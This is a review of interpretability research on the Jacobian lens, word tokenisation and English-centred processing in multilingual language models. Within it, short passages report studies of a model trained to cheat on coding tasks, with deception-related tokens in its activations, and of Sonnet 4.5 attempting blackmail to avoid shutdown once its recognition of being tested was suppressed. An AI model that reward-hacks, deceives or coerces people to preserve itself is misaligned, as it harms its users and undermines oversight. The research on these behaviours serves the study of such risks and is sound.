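The J-lens can miss information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each line at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters the line contains. Yet no number tokens appeared in the readout for one passage during this task. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the line's length, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the model answered "46". Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to "65". When the model was asked only for the number's first letter, the same swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar on eleven passages.

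Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space handles reports and flexible reasoning, while routine processing can go on without it. So a word's absence from the lens readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Which words appear depends partly on the question in the prompt. The label "adjective" appeared when they asked which part of speech would come next, but not when they asked for the next word, even though the model answered with an adjective. Asking about a category can thus bring its name into the readout. This need not be an artifact, since the question may change what the model computes, but it makes the readout a poor guide to the categories the model uses when nobody asks about them.

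Instructions have a similar effect. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the readout at several layers. Telling models to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling them to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction about it.

A word can also appear in the readout when the task does not depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations of the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The contrast held across eight passages. It may reflect a split between flexible and routine processing, but the edit covered only the question, so the model could also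 have copied the language from the unedited passage.

A broader experiment removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to output. At its strongest, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given text, but made translations, summaries and sonnets much worse. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, which fits the idea that written steps can replace some of the internal ones.

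### One-token names and flat lists

The lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that have a one-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that the two belong together. A more abstract concept may be spread over many loosely related tokens even if the model stores it along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues propose vectors for longer expressions, but think these methods could be improved. They couldn't make sense of some readouts, and don't know whether these contain noise, concepts without a one-token name, or something they failed to recognise.

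A ranked list also leaves out the relations between concepts. A readout containing "dog", "bite" and "man" doesn't show who bit whom. If the model answers questions about such relations correctly, it must keep them somewhere, and Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the workspace itself has structure that the list leaves out.

### Word lists for deception and ethics

A model's vocabulary is too large to inspect in full at every layer and position, so researchers often count words from a shorter list. They must then choose which words to include, a choice the lens seemed to make unnecessary. In tests by Donnelly and colleagues, the result depended heavily on this choice.

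Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and similar listed words, including variants, were among the top ten tokens at the start of the model's answers to 40 ordinary coding requests. The words appeared many times in the cheating model and almost never in a normally trained one. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a sign of deceptive intent. But the words were already common in an earlier version of the model, which had been trained only on invented documents about cheating and had not yet gone through reinforcement learning on real tasks. Those documents could have made the subject of cheating more prominent without giving the model any intention to deceive. Nanda warns that this kind of training can leave a model always representing the narrow subject of its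 training data.

In the ethics experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted it, then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarise a session in which an agent had invented a software bug. Training reduced its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. The researchers then collected the tokens that had risen most in the J-lens readout, kept the 176 that were on a hand-made list of terms for ethics and reflection, and removed their vectors. This raised the score to 0.22, while removing the same vectors from the untrained model left its score at 0.25.

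This is stronger evidence than a word count that the improvement depends on those directions. It does not show that their ethical meaning matters, because the filter hid any other words that had risen. Removing an equal number of unrelated words that had risen as much would help test whether it does. The effect was less specific in the second test, which used role-play with hidden deceptive instructions. Removing 63 terms raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

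A third list contained 28 tokens such as "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". Gurnee and colleagues selected them from readouts on six versions of a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They removed these tokens' vectors while the model responded to the same six prompts. The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They conclude that recognising a test is one cause of the model's good behaviour here. Nanda still expects some real effect, but he offers what he calls a boring alternative explanation. The edit may simply stop the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes early in its reasoning affects its later decisions.

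### Empty early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens returns mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether this comes from the model or from the lens. The early layers may still be interpreting the text and contain nothing ready to be put into words. Or they may contain such content in a form the lens cannot read, because the average Jacobian has to summarise everything that happens between those layers and the last one.

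The best evidence for a real change in the model comes from an experiment that doesn't need the lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country with a mixture of two countries' vectors and changed the proportions in small steps. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, it moved smoothly as the proportions changed. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, close to where the lens's readouts become meaningful, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other.

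Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind because their theory predicts that information enters the workspace either fully or not at all. Equal steps in the input produce a visible gap in the activations, so the jump also passes the check that the evenly spread quantity failed earlier. The jump shows that the model's processing changes at this depth, but not that the earlier layers contain no words.

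Yan and colleagues give a reason to suspect the lens as well. A linear map cannot reproduce the curved parts of a function, and the average Jacobian is not the best linear map when activations aren't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors are largest in the early layers and shrink toward the final layer. The early layers may contain less that can be put into words, and the lens may also miss part of what is there.

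### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model whose weights are public. They built their lens from 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word that the model is about to name | weak but positive effect |
| Comparing J-lens vectors between layers | similar blocks of layers, but less clean |
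| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | moderate success |
| Tasks with typing errors and with other languages | replicated |
| Word associations | low scores, though Nanda counts it as a success |
| Questions that need two facts | swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Planning rhymes, arithmetic | failed |

Nanda says the core claims replicated. He says the failures may be due to mistakes in the experiments or to a weaker model, and suggests that his questions were too easy. The questions included pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be so closely related that inserting a country's vector also inserts part of its capital's.

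The failures still matter because Nanda could not reproduce the parts of the original study that he found most convincing. His review calls the edits to intermediate steps its most compelling evidence and names the rhymes and the arithmetic among the best examples. On Qwen, the lens found relevant words and its vectors had some effect on the output, but the evidence for a store of intermediate results still comes mainly from Claude models.

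He nonetheless believes that Claude has such a store and that the J-lens gives rough access to it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and return false positives. Inaccurate directions should affect editing more than reading, because an edit also adds the error to the activation. He recommends the lens for forming hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but is less confident that it can confirm them.

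### Why a workspace might consist of words

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why the workspace is made of words. The first is that a language model can act only by producing tokens. Every intermediate result must eventually affect a choice of words, so it is convenient to store results in a form close to the vocabulary. People also act with their bodies, which may be why their thoughts include images and movements. If this explanation is right, models that generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

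The second explanation is that a language model's input is mostly text, like its output, so tokens may be the simplest format for everything in between. A brain, by contrast, has to translate between what the senses deliver and what the muscles need.

Nanda's explanation is that many parts of a network have to end up using the same direction for a concept during training, and it hardly matters which. Different training texts push that direction in more or less arbitrary ways, and most of these pushes cancel out. A slight but consistent push towards the direction for saying the word could then determine which direction the network ends up using.

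All three explanations assume that the workspace consists of words, and the J-lens could not have found a workspace made of anything else. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their account may be incomplete. The strongest evidence for words is that the remainders of their vectors had little effect, but those vectors represented things like sports, countries and animals, all of which have names. They did not look for concepts that the model reasons with but no word expresses, so their experiments can't rule out that the workspace contains some.

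In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) built a Jacobian lens for models that answer questions about pictures. They averaged the Jacobians from each image patch to the positions where the model handles text, then read the patches as vocabulary tokens. At first, the same uninformative tokens ranked above the object's name for different pictures. They had to subtract the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs to bring out the name.

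Huang and Wang also found that a set of words captured a visual concept better than its name alone, and that edits using more of these words generally had a stronger effect. This could mean that the model stores something richer than a one-token name. The words can't show this, because Huang and Wang's lens also translates every image patch into the vocabulary. Their models produce only text, so the prediction about models that generate images remains untested.

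## Words split into several tokens

The vocabulary that limits the Jacobian lens comes from a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training, with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens and rare words stay split into several, which keeps the number of tokens in a typical text low.

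The method uses symbol counts rather than meaning, so it can split a word anywhere. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B's tokeniser splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The token "he" joins the last letter of "north" to the first letter of "east". Capitalisation also affects the split, so "Hawaii" becomes two tokens but "hawaii" becomes four.

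These boundaries cause problems for any tool that works one token at a time. "Black hole" is two tokens, so a lens scores "black" and "hole" separately, and "black" could also belong to "black coffee". If a tokeniser cuts numbers into digits, 22 becomes "2" and "2", and a ranked list contains "2" only once, whether the model is calculating with 2, 22 or 222. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda thinks such a model probably still has a single direction for twenty-two. If so, a tool that reports only digits splits a concept that the model represents as a whole.

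The tokeniser can also cause real differences in the activations. In a model that splits numbers into digits, 9 is one token and 10 is two, so the extra token could contribute to a gap like the one Cacioli measured between 9 and 10.

### How models rebuild words

Analysing word fragments separately is misleading only if the model works with larger units. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of whole words in Llama2-7B. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping word beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They classified each item as a word or nonword using the four nearest neighbours of its last-token activation. This barely separated the two groups in the first layers, but was 89 per cent accurate at layer 13. Accuracy reached only 61 per cent at the second-to-last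 token of longer words, so most of the difference appears once the word is complete.

Kaplan and colleagues next tried to recover the words themselves. They cut single-token words at random into two to five pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model rebuilds the word, the activation at "ts" should come to resemble the input vector for "cats". At layer 15, the original word was the closest vocabulary entry for more than 80 per cent of the words, and 93.2 per cent matched in at least one layer. For words broken up by typing errors, the match rate peaked at about 40 per cent.

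Words that always take several tokens have no vector of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used the Patchscopes technique, copying the last token's activation into a new prompt designed to make the model repeat a word. In 77.4 per cent of cases, the model wrote out the full word when given the activation from at least one layer. The other 22.6 per cent may be missing from what the researchers call the model's inner lexicon, or the prompt may have failed to bring out words that were there.

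Feucht and colleagues found a less direct sign of the same process. They trained linear probes to predict a token and its neighbors from the activation at that token's position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at other tokens. They suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens as it forms a representation of the whole word or name. But the probes were trained on tokens of every kind, so the information might instead have moved to directions that the probes do not use.

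They used this drop to list the units that a model seems to treat as wholes. A sequence scores highly if information about its own tokens fades between layers 1 and 9, and loses points if information about tokens outside it fades too. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9 per cent were multi-token words or names. It missed more than 98 per cent of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5 per cent of the sequences were words or names, and many of the rest were phrases such as "gold medalists". This low figure may not mean that the method failed, because the researchers chose words and names as the standard, and Llama-3-8B may use longer units. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that no independent list of a model's units exists, so a high score could also be an error in the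 method.

### Where the pieces come together

More recent work has used causal interventions to find the parts of the network that rebuild split words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compared pairs of artificially split words that share a piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". Near the end of Llama2-7B, the activations for the split and unsplit versions of "poor" have a cosine similarity of 0.91, but only 0.48 for "error".

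Busigin and Pinter copied one component's output at a time from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word. With pairs like "poor" and "error", which differ in the first piece, copying the attention output at layer 1 closed 53 per cent of the gap. With pairs like "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", which share the first piece, it closed only 1 per cent. For these pairs, copying the output of the layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore seems to carry information about the first piece to the last position, where the MLP combines it with the piece already there. They found this pattern in all twelve models they tested, although in some the process took up to ten layers.

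A model can fail to rebuild a word from its tokens, and then the separate fragments fairly describe what the model is doing. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model continues with words like "technology", as it does for the unsplit word. When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model's predictions include "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A tool that merged every word's tokens before analyzing them would hide this failure.

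The two studies disagree about how the MLP works. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving words from a store. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the MLP's output by factors from 0 to 1 and found that the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly with the factor. They conclude that this rules out a discrete lookup, which seems too strong. Even if the MLP had looked up a stored vector, adding half of that vector would still move the activation part of the way. Changing the MLP's input in small steps would be a better test, since a lookup should then make the output jump.

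All of Busigin and Pinter's measurements need a single-token version of the word for comparison. Rare words, technical terms and most names don't have one, which is also why an ordinary lens can't show them as whole words.

### How Concept Lens reads a phrase

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the J-lens to phrases with a method called Concept Lens. In its main example, Llama-3.1-8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unspoken intermediate concept is "black hole". At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" would not distinguish "black hole" from "hole black", which has the same average.

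The first stage, Propose, produces candidate phrases. It takes tokens from several parts of the J-lens ranking and treats each as the possible first token of a phrase. The same language model then continues the phrase from a prompt containing the original text, a statement that a model reading the text will think of a concept, and the first token. Given "black", for example, it can continue with "hole".

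The second stage, Score, gives each candidate a vector. It puts the phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember the concept, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The activations over this last sentence contain some trace of the phrase. Subtracting the usual activation at each position removes most of what comes from the sentence itself, and a weighted average of the remainders gives the candidate's vector v. The method then compares v with h, the activation under study. When both come from the same layer, ranking by the score is equivalent to ranking by these cosines:

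phrase: cos(norm(J v), norm(J h))

single token: cos(u, norm(J h))

Here J is the J-lens's average Jacobian and u is the token's unembedding vector. Phrases and single tokens therefore appear in one ranked list. The score does not depend on how probable the phrase was in the first stage.

### Splitting words that have a known direction

A phrase like "black hole" has no J-lens vector of its own to compare with v. Gong and colleagues therefore tested v on 500 words that do have one, because each is a single token in all five of their models. They split each word into two tokens, such as "air" and "port", calculated v from the pieces, and checked which of the 500 words' original J-lens vectors was most similar to v.

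The most similar vector belonged to the right word in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The average of the two fragments' vectors identified the right word in at most 66.8 per cent of cases, and the first fragment's vector alone in at most 58.2 per cent. The models evidently still represent most of these words despite the split, and the method finds a direction for the word that its fragments' vectors do not provide.

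This is compatible with the failures that Busigin and Pinter found. The rebuilt vector can be some distance from the original and still match the right word out of 500, because it only has to be closer to that word than to the other 499. The prompt also signals that a concept follows, which may help the model join the pieces.

Gong and colleagues chose the weights in the average to match J-lens vectors, using 300 other single-token words, so the result shows agreement with the J-lens but cannot reveal errors that both methods share. The word also appears in the prompt from which they calculate v, so the test doesn't show whether the method can read a concept that appears nowhere in the text.

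### Proposing a concept and scoring it

For that task, Gong and colleagues wrote 2,400 fill-in prompts like the one about the event horizon. Each describes a concept of two to four tokens without naming it, and asks for one of its properties. A reading counts as successful if the concept reaches the top ten at any of the model's middle layers. They used both the J-lens and the R-lens, a variant intended to work better in early layers. For comparison, they tested Template Lens, which stores vectors for a fixed list of phrases, in this case 38,400. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models:

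| Method | Concept among the candidates | Concept in the top ten | Top ten when researchers add the concept to the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5 | 36.6 | 89.0 |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7 | 54.5 | 89.9 |
| Template Lens | 25.7 | 21.7 | 74.0 |

Most failures happen because the right phrase is not on the list to be scored. When it is on the list, it usually ranks highly, but with the J-lens it is there less than half the time. A phrase missing from Concept Lens's output is therefore weak evidence about the model, just as a missing word is for the J-lens. The same weakness is easier to see in Template Lens, whose list contains only a quarter of the concepts.

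### What Concept Lens imposes

The candidates come from a language model that sees the original prompt, so it can guess "black hole" from the description without using any activations, as a reader who knows some physics could. Gong and colleagues measured this by removing the first-token clue and letting the model propose phrases from the prompt alone. The right phrase was among the candidates in 54.1 per cent of cases on average, more often than with the J-lens's clues. The R-lens's clues improved on this for four of the five models, but on Qwen3.6-27B they reduced the figure from 61.7 to 43.0 per cent.

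The defence is that the second stage checks each guess against the activation. To test this, Gong and colleagues took pairs of prompts about different concepts and swapped their activations, keeping the candidates and their vectors fixed. With the right activation, a prompt's own concept ranked above its partner's in 92.7 to 99.2 per cent of comparisons. With the swapped activation, the target mostly dropped out of the top ten candidates. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of targets in the top ten fell from 71.1 to 1.0 per cent.

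So the ranking depends on the activation, but this does not show that the model had inferred the concept, because an activation also contains information about the words in the prompt. An activation that encoded only "gravity" and "light" would probably still be closer to "black hole" than to an unrelated partner. Gong and colleagues note that the model may answer without representing the concept their prompts imply.

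A comparison with plain language modelling strengthens this concern. For cases where the model had proposed the right phrase from the prompt alone, a baseline ranked phrases by their probability as a continuation, without using intermediate activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, Concept Lens placed the right phrase in the top ten in 98.3 per cent of cases, compared with 70.6 per cent for the probability ranking. On the two Qwen models and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it led by only about 2 to 4 points, even though it could use its best result from many layers and the probability ranking had one attempt. On Qwen3-14B, the probability ranking put the right phrase first more often (32.7 per cent compared with 20.1). Choosing cases where the prompt already suggests the phrase favours the probability ranking, but most of the success on the Qwen models and the larger Llama does not require reading hidden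 thoughts.

The results also change with the form of the question. The J-lens version found 31.5 per cent of the concepts in Qwen3-14B on the original prompts. On a subset that Gong and colleagues could reword mechanically, it found between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent, depending on which of three forms they used. They suggest that the model may not form the concept consistently under the new wording. They may be right, but the numbers would be the same if the model formed the concept and the tool missed it.

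Interventions provide better evidence that the model uses the phrase vectors. Gong and colleagues removed the vector for a prompt's own concept and added the vector for its partner's. The partner's answer reached the top ten in 27.6 to 60.9 per cent of trials, compared with at most 4.8 per cent when they added random directions. These swaps used the known concepts, so the proposal stage did not affect them. However, a vector calculated after the model has read "black hole" could also contain associated facts, including the answer itself.

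In one demonstration, the model gives the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to two puzzles, one of which contains contradictory statements. Concept Lens ranks "contradiction between the statements" highly only for that puzzle. This difference is informative, but a language model wrote the phrase after seeing the puzzle, so the model under study may represent something less specific, such as a general sign that the text is odd.

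### Chinese tokens for "what does this mean"

A different vocabulary can let the same method detect a concept it would otherwise miss. During the replication on Qwen, Nanda and his colleagues noticed four Chinese tokens in the readouts, including 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). These phrases are evidently common enough in Chinese text to have their own tokens. The English equivalent takes several tokens, so the J-lens could at best return "what" or "mean", which a researcher would probably ignore.

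The Chinese tokens first appeared at the line break after a line about a drummer boy marching. A line break there suggests that the text is a song or a poem, and the words "song" and "poem" appeared in the readout soon after. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became much less common. They also appeared on crossword clues, wordplay and strings of random characters, and less often on Wikipedia articles. Nanda calls them meta-tokens because they seem to describe a process the model is running rather than the content of the text.

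To test whether the directions matter, the researchers pushed activations away from them while the model responded to puns, continued rhymes or answered messages marked "(wordplay)". The model normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," but with the push it listed the health benefits of eggs. A language model judged 50 responses to each prompt, and recognition of the context fell more than it did when the researchers pushed along random directions.

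Nanda calls these results preliminary. The researchers used only two prompts for each kind of task, chosen because the tokens were prominent there, and picked the quoted responses by hand. For every prompt and direction, they used the strongest push that left the output coherent, so the model may have lost some ability it needs to recognise a joke. Pushing at any single position had no effect. Removing the tokens' directions also had little effect. An inexact direction would explain this, since removing it would leave part of the concept behind.

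Even if the directions matter, the tokens may not name a process. A confusing sentence makes people more likely to ask what it means, and the J-lens would detect that. Nanda accepts that the tokens could merely indicate confusion or be a side effect of resolving it. Steering with other tokens that are common after confusing text would be a stricter control than steering with random directions.

A further search for meta-tokens found some candidates, but he finds none of them as interesting. He suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar concepts that single-token vectors cannot detect. Concept Lens could be used to test this because it can score the phrase "what does this mean". If the phrase ranked higher on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones in such a model, the concept would not depend on having its own token.

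## English words read from text in other languages

Chinese tokens appeared in readouts of Qwen on English text, but the reverse case, English words in readouts of text in other languages, is better known. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens, which scores an intermediate activation with the model's final unembedding, to Llama-2 models given tasks in Chinese, French, German and Russian. In the middle layers, the lens returned English words.

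English makes up 89.7 per cent of Llama-2's training text and Chinese only 0.13 per cent. The model might therefore translate a question into English, work out the answer and translate it back, but these proportions alone don't show that it does. If it does, English metaphors and associations could influence what it writes in every other language.

### From "fleur" to 花

Wendler and colleagues used three tasks. The translation prompts listed four words with their translations, for example from French into Chinese, and then a fifth word for the model to translate. If the fifth word was "fleur", the correct next token was 花 ("flower"). In the repetition task, the model copied a word, and in the cloze task, it filled a gap in a sentence, such as one about what a ball is for. The Chinese words were all single tokens with single-token English translations, so the researchers could read the probabilities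 of both words directly from the lens at every layer.

When the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model translated into Chinese, neither the English word nor the Chinese word stood out in the first 40 of its 80 layers. The English word dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word after that. The order was mostly the same in smaller Llama-2 models, in Mistral-7B and for other languages. The main exception was copying Chinese words, where the Chinese word rose alongside the English one. Wendler and colleagues think tokenisation may be responsible. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. English seems to dominate less when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

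English dominated the readout, but most of the activation pointed in directions that barely affect the next-token scores. Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers work in a "concept space" shared by many languages, and that its concepts lie closer to English tokens because the model has seen so much English. They do not conclude that the model translates into English, but later papers have not always kept this distinction. *LinguaMap* (2026), for instance, cites the study as evidence of an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon.

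### Three explanations for the same readout

At least three explanations fit these results:

- The model translates into English. The middle layers contain the English word, and later layers translate it.
- The model uses shared concepts that happen to be better aligned with English output vectors than with those of other languages.
- The readout favours English tokens. The shared concepts are no better aligned with English, but the lens gives English tokens higher scores.

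The third explanation is possible because a lens score depends on length as well as direction. A token's score, the dot product of its output vector u with the activation h, equals |u| · |h| · cos(u, h). The length of h is the same for every token, so the ranking depends only on |u| · cos(u, h). Suppose an English token has a slightly longer vector than its French translation:

| Token | Length | Cosine with activation | Score | Score divided by length |
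|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| French | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The English token ranks higher although the French token is better aligned with the activation. Dividing each score by the length of the token's vector reverses the order. The scores differ by only 0.03 because the table leaves out the length of the activation h. Normalised activations in Llama-2-70B have a length of about 90, so the full difference would be about 2.7, and the lens would give the English token about 15 times the probability of the French one (e^2.7 ≈ 15).

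In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that the English words in Anthropic's multilingual results may be a measurement artifact. He expects a word and its translation to have similar vectors that differ mainly by a component for the language. English vectors may be slightly longer because English words are more common. He also says that longer vectors have more variable scores, so they are more likely to appear in a list of the top-ranked tokens.

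This second effect could make English words appear in the list more than four times as often as French ones, even if the activation had nothing to do with either language. Suppose the cosines of unrelated tokens follow the same normal distribution around zero in both languages. With the lengths above, English scores spread 1.2 times as widely, so a cutoff three standard deviations above the average French score is 2.5 standard deviations above the average English one. An English token would pass it about 0.62 per cent of the time and a French token about 0.13 per cent.

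Individual tokens do differ in length by this much. Wendler and colleagues give a mean length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so a token one standard deviation above the mean is 15 per cent longer than average. They do not give separate figures for English and other languages, which the objection depends on.

A length bias might explain why the lens returns "flower" before 花, but it cannot explain why the lens returns "flower" rather than "window", so the activation must contain something about flowers. Dividing by length can also distort the comparison. The model chooses its output using undivided scores, and an English vector could be longer because it contains more of the shared concept. In the table, the activation is closer to English by dot product but closer to French by angle. Nanda still thinks the overall evidence suggests that the model uses English by default, though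 he suspects that Chinese models use a mixture of Chinese and English.

### Which words and which models

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to four models writing whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They asked each model for 720 sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the readout. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages.

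Nouns and verbs often appeared in English in the readout, while prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the English words for "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun) appeared, but those for "du" and "le" did not. This is evidence against a uniform bias towards English tokens, which should affect "the" as well as "water". However, grammatical words often lack a clear equivalent. "Du" can mean "of the" or "some", or go untranslated, so a search for its translation is more likely to fail.

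Models with more multilingual training generally show less English in the readout. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, repeated the translation task without English as a source or target. English words still competed strongly with the correct ones in Llama-2-7B, less so in Aya-23-8B, and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared Qwen-3 with two models adapted to Japanese, Swallow and CAT-Thinking, as they began their written reasoning. Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than the other two.

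These comparisons do not distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict that training affects the results. A model trained mostly on English might learn to translate into English, or learn concepts that align better with it. If Nanda is right that common tokens have longer vectors, more Japanese training would also lengthen the vectors of Japanese tokens. The lens would then return more Japanese, even if the concepts in the middle layers had not changed.

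### Changing the language without the concept

Activation patching avoids the lens by copying an activation from one run of a model into another and observing the output. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it to find out when Llama-2-7B settles on a language and when it settles on a concept. One prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the other for "lemon" to be translated from French into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Across 200 such pairs, the main result depended on the layer:

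| Layer at which they copied the activation | Model's most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied activation already determined the language of the answer, but the concept still came from the second prompt. So the model can use language and concept separately. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

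They then tested whether languages share a representation of a concept. They averaged the activations for a word such as "book" over prompts in several languages and inserted the average into a new translation prompt. If each language had its own representation, the average should have been an unusable mixture. Instead, the model translated the concept better than before. They report similar findings for six other models, including Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

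This is strong evidence for a shared format, but it does not show that the format is neutral between languages. A model that had already translated every source word into English would also pass the test, because the researchers would be averaging English representations that were much the same.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) argue that English does come first. They looked for sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the last-token activation from the successful prompt into the failing one. To separate language from content, they also copied activations from successful translations of unrelated sentences. They judged the results by the text the model produced.

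When the successful prompt asked for English, copying its activation raised similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. An activation from an unrelated sentence had almost the same effect (7.8 and 28.5 points), so the copied activation was changing the language rather than the content. From layer 17, an activation from the matching sentence worked better than an unrelated one (36.1 points compared with 31.8). In a multiple-choice reading test, copying the matching activation gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17, so the content became available at layer 17 in this test too. With an unrelated activation, accuracy stayed close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Qian and Scherrer place the choice of a specific non-English language later, at layer 24.

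They interpret the first switch as a default towards English. But in the comparison that produced these numbers, every successful prompt ended with a request for English, so the copied activation may have contained that request. The evidence for a default would be clearer if the output were still English after copying from a prompt that asked for Swedish. When Dumas and colleagues copied from a prompt that asked for Italian, the output became Italian before the concept changed. The two results come from different models, one tested on single words and the other on whole sentences.

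### English directions that change other languages

If middle layers are closer to English, English directions should work well for changing what a model writes in other languages. Schut and colleagues tested this with steering vectors, which they added to the activations to make a model write about a chosen topic. They calculated these vectors from example sentences, for instance by subtracting activations for "hate" from those for "love". They used 72 target words in five languages and counted a trial as a success if the target word appeared in the output and the sentence remained coherent.

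Steering vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. The length of a token's output vector cannot directly explain this, because the steering vectors come from activations. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose these words in an English-centred space. But English vectors might instead work better because they are more accurate. The models have read more English and usually split its words into fewer tokens, so their activations for English sentences may contain less noise.

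Schut and colleagues also found signs that the models share representations across languages. Vectors for the same concept in different languages were fairly similar, and the models seemed to store facts about capital cities in similar layers regardless of language. When the researchers mixed the activations for a question in two languages, accuracy changed little, although the models tended to answer in English.

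In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). The middle-layer J-lens readout showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they swapped the J-lens vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长, the Chinese for "long". The readout also included the word "Chinese", which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that the model represents the language it needs to translate into.

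The swap shows that directions labelled with English words can influence a Chinese answer in this example. The swap would also work if "big" and 大 shared one concept direction that the lens labelled in English. Swapping the J-lens vectors for 大 and 长 at the same layers would be a useful comparison. If the English swap worked much better, the direction would be more than a shared concept with an English label.

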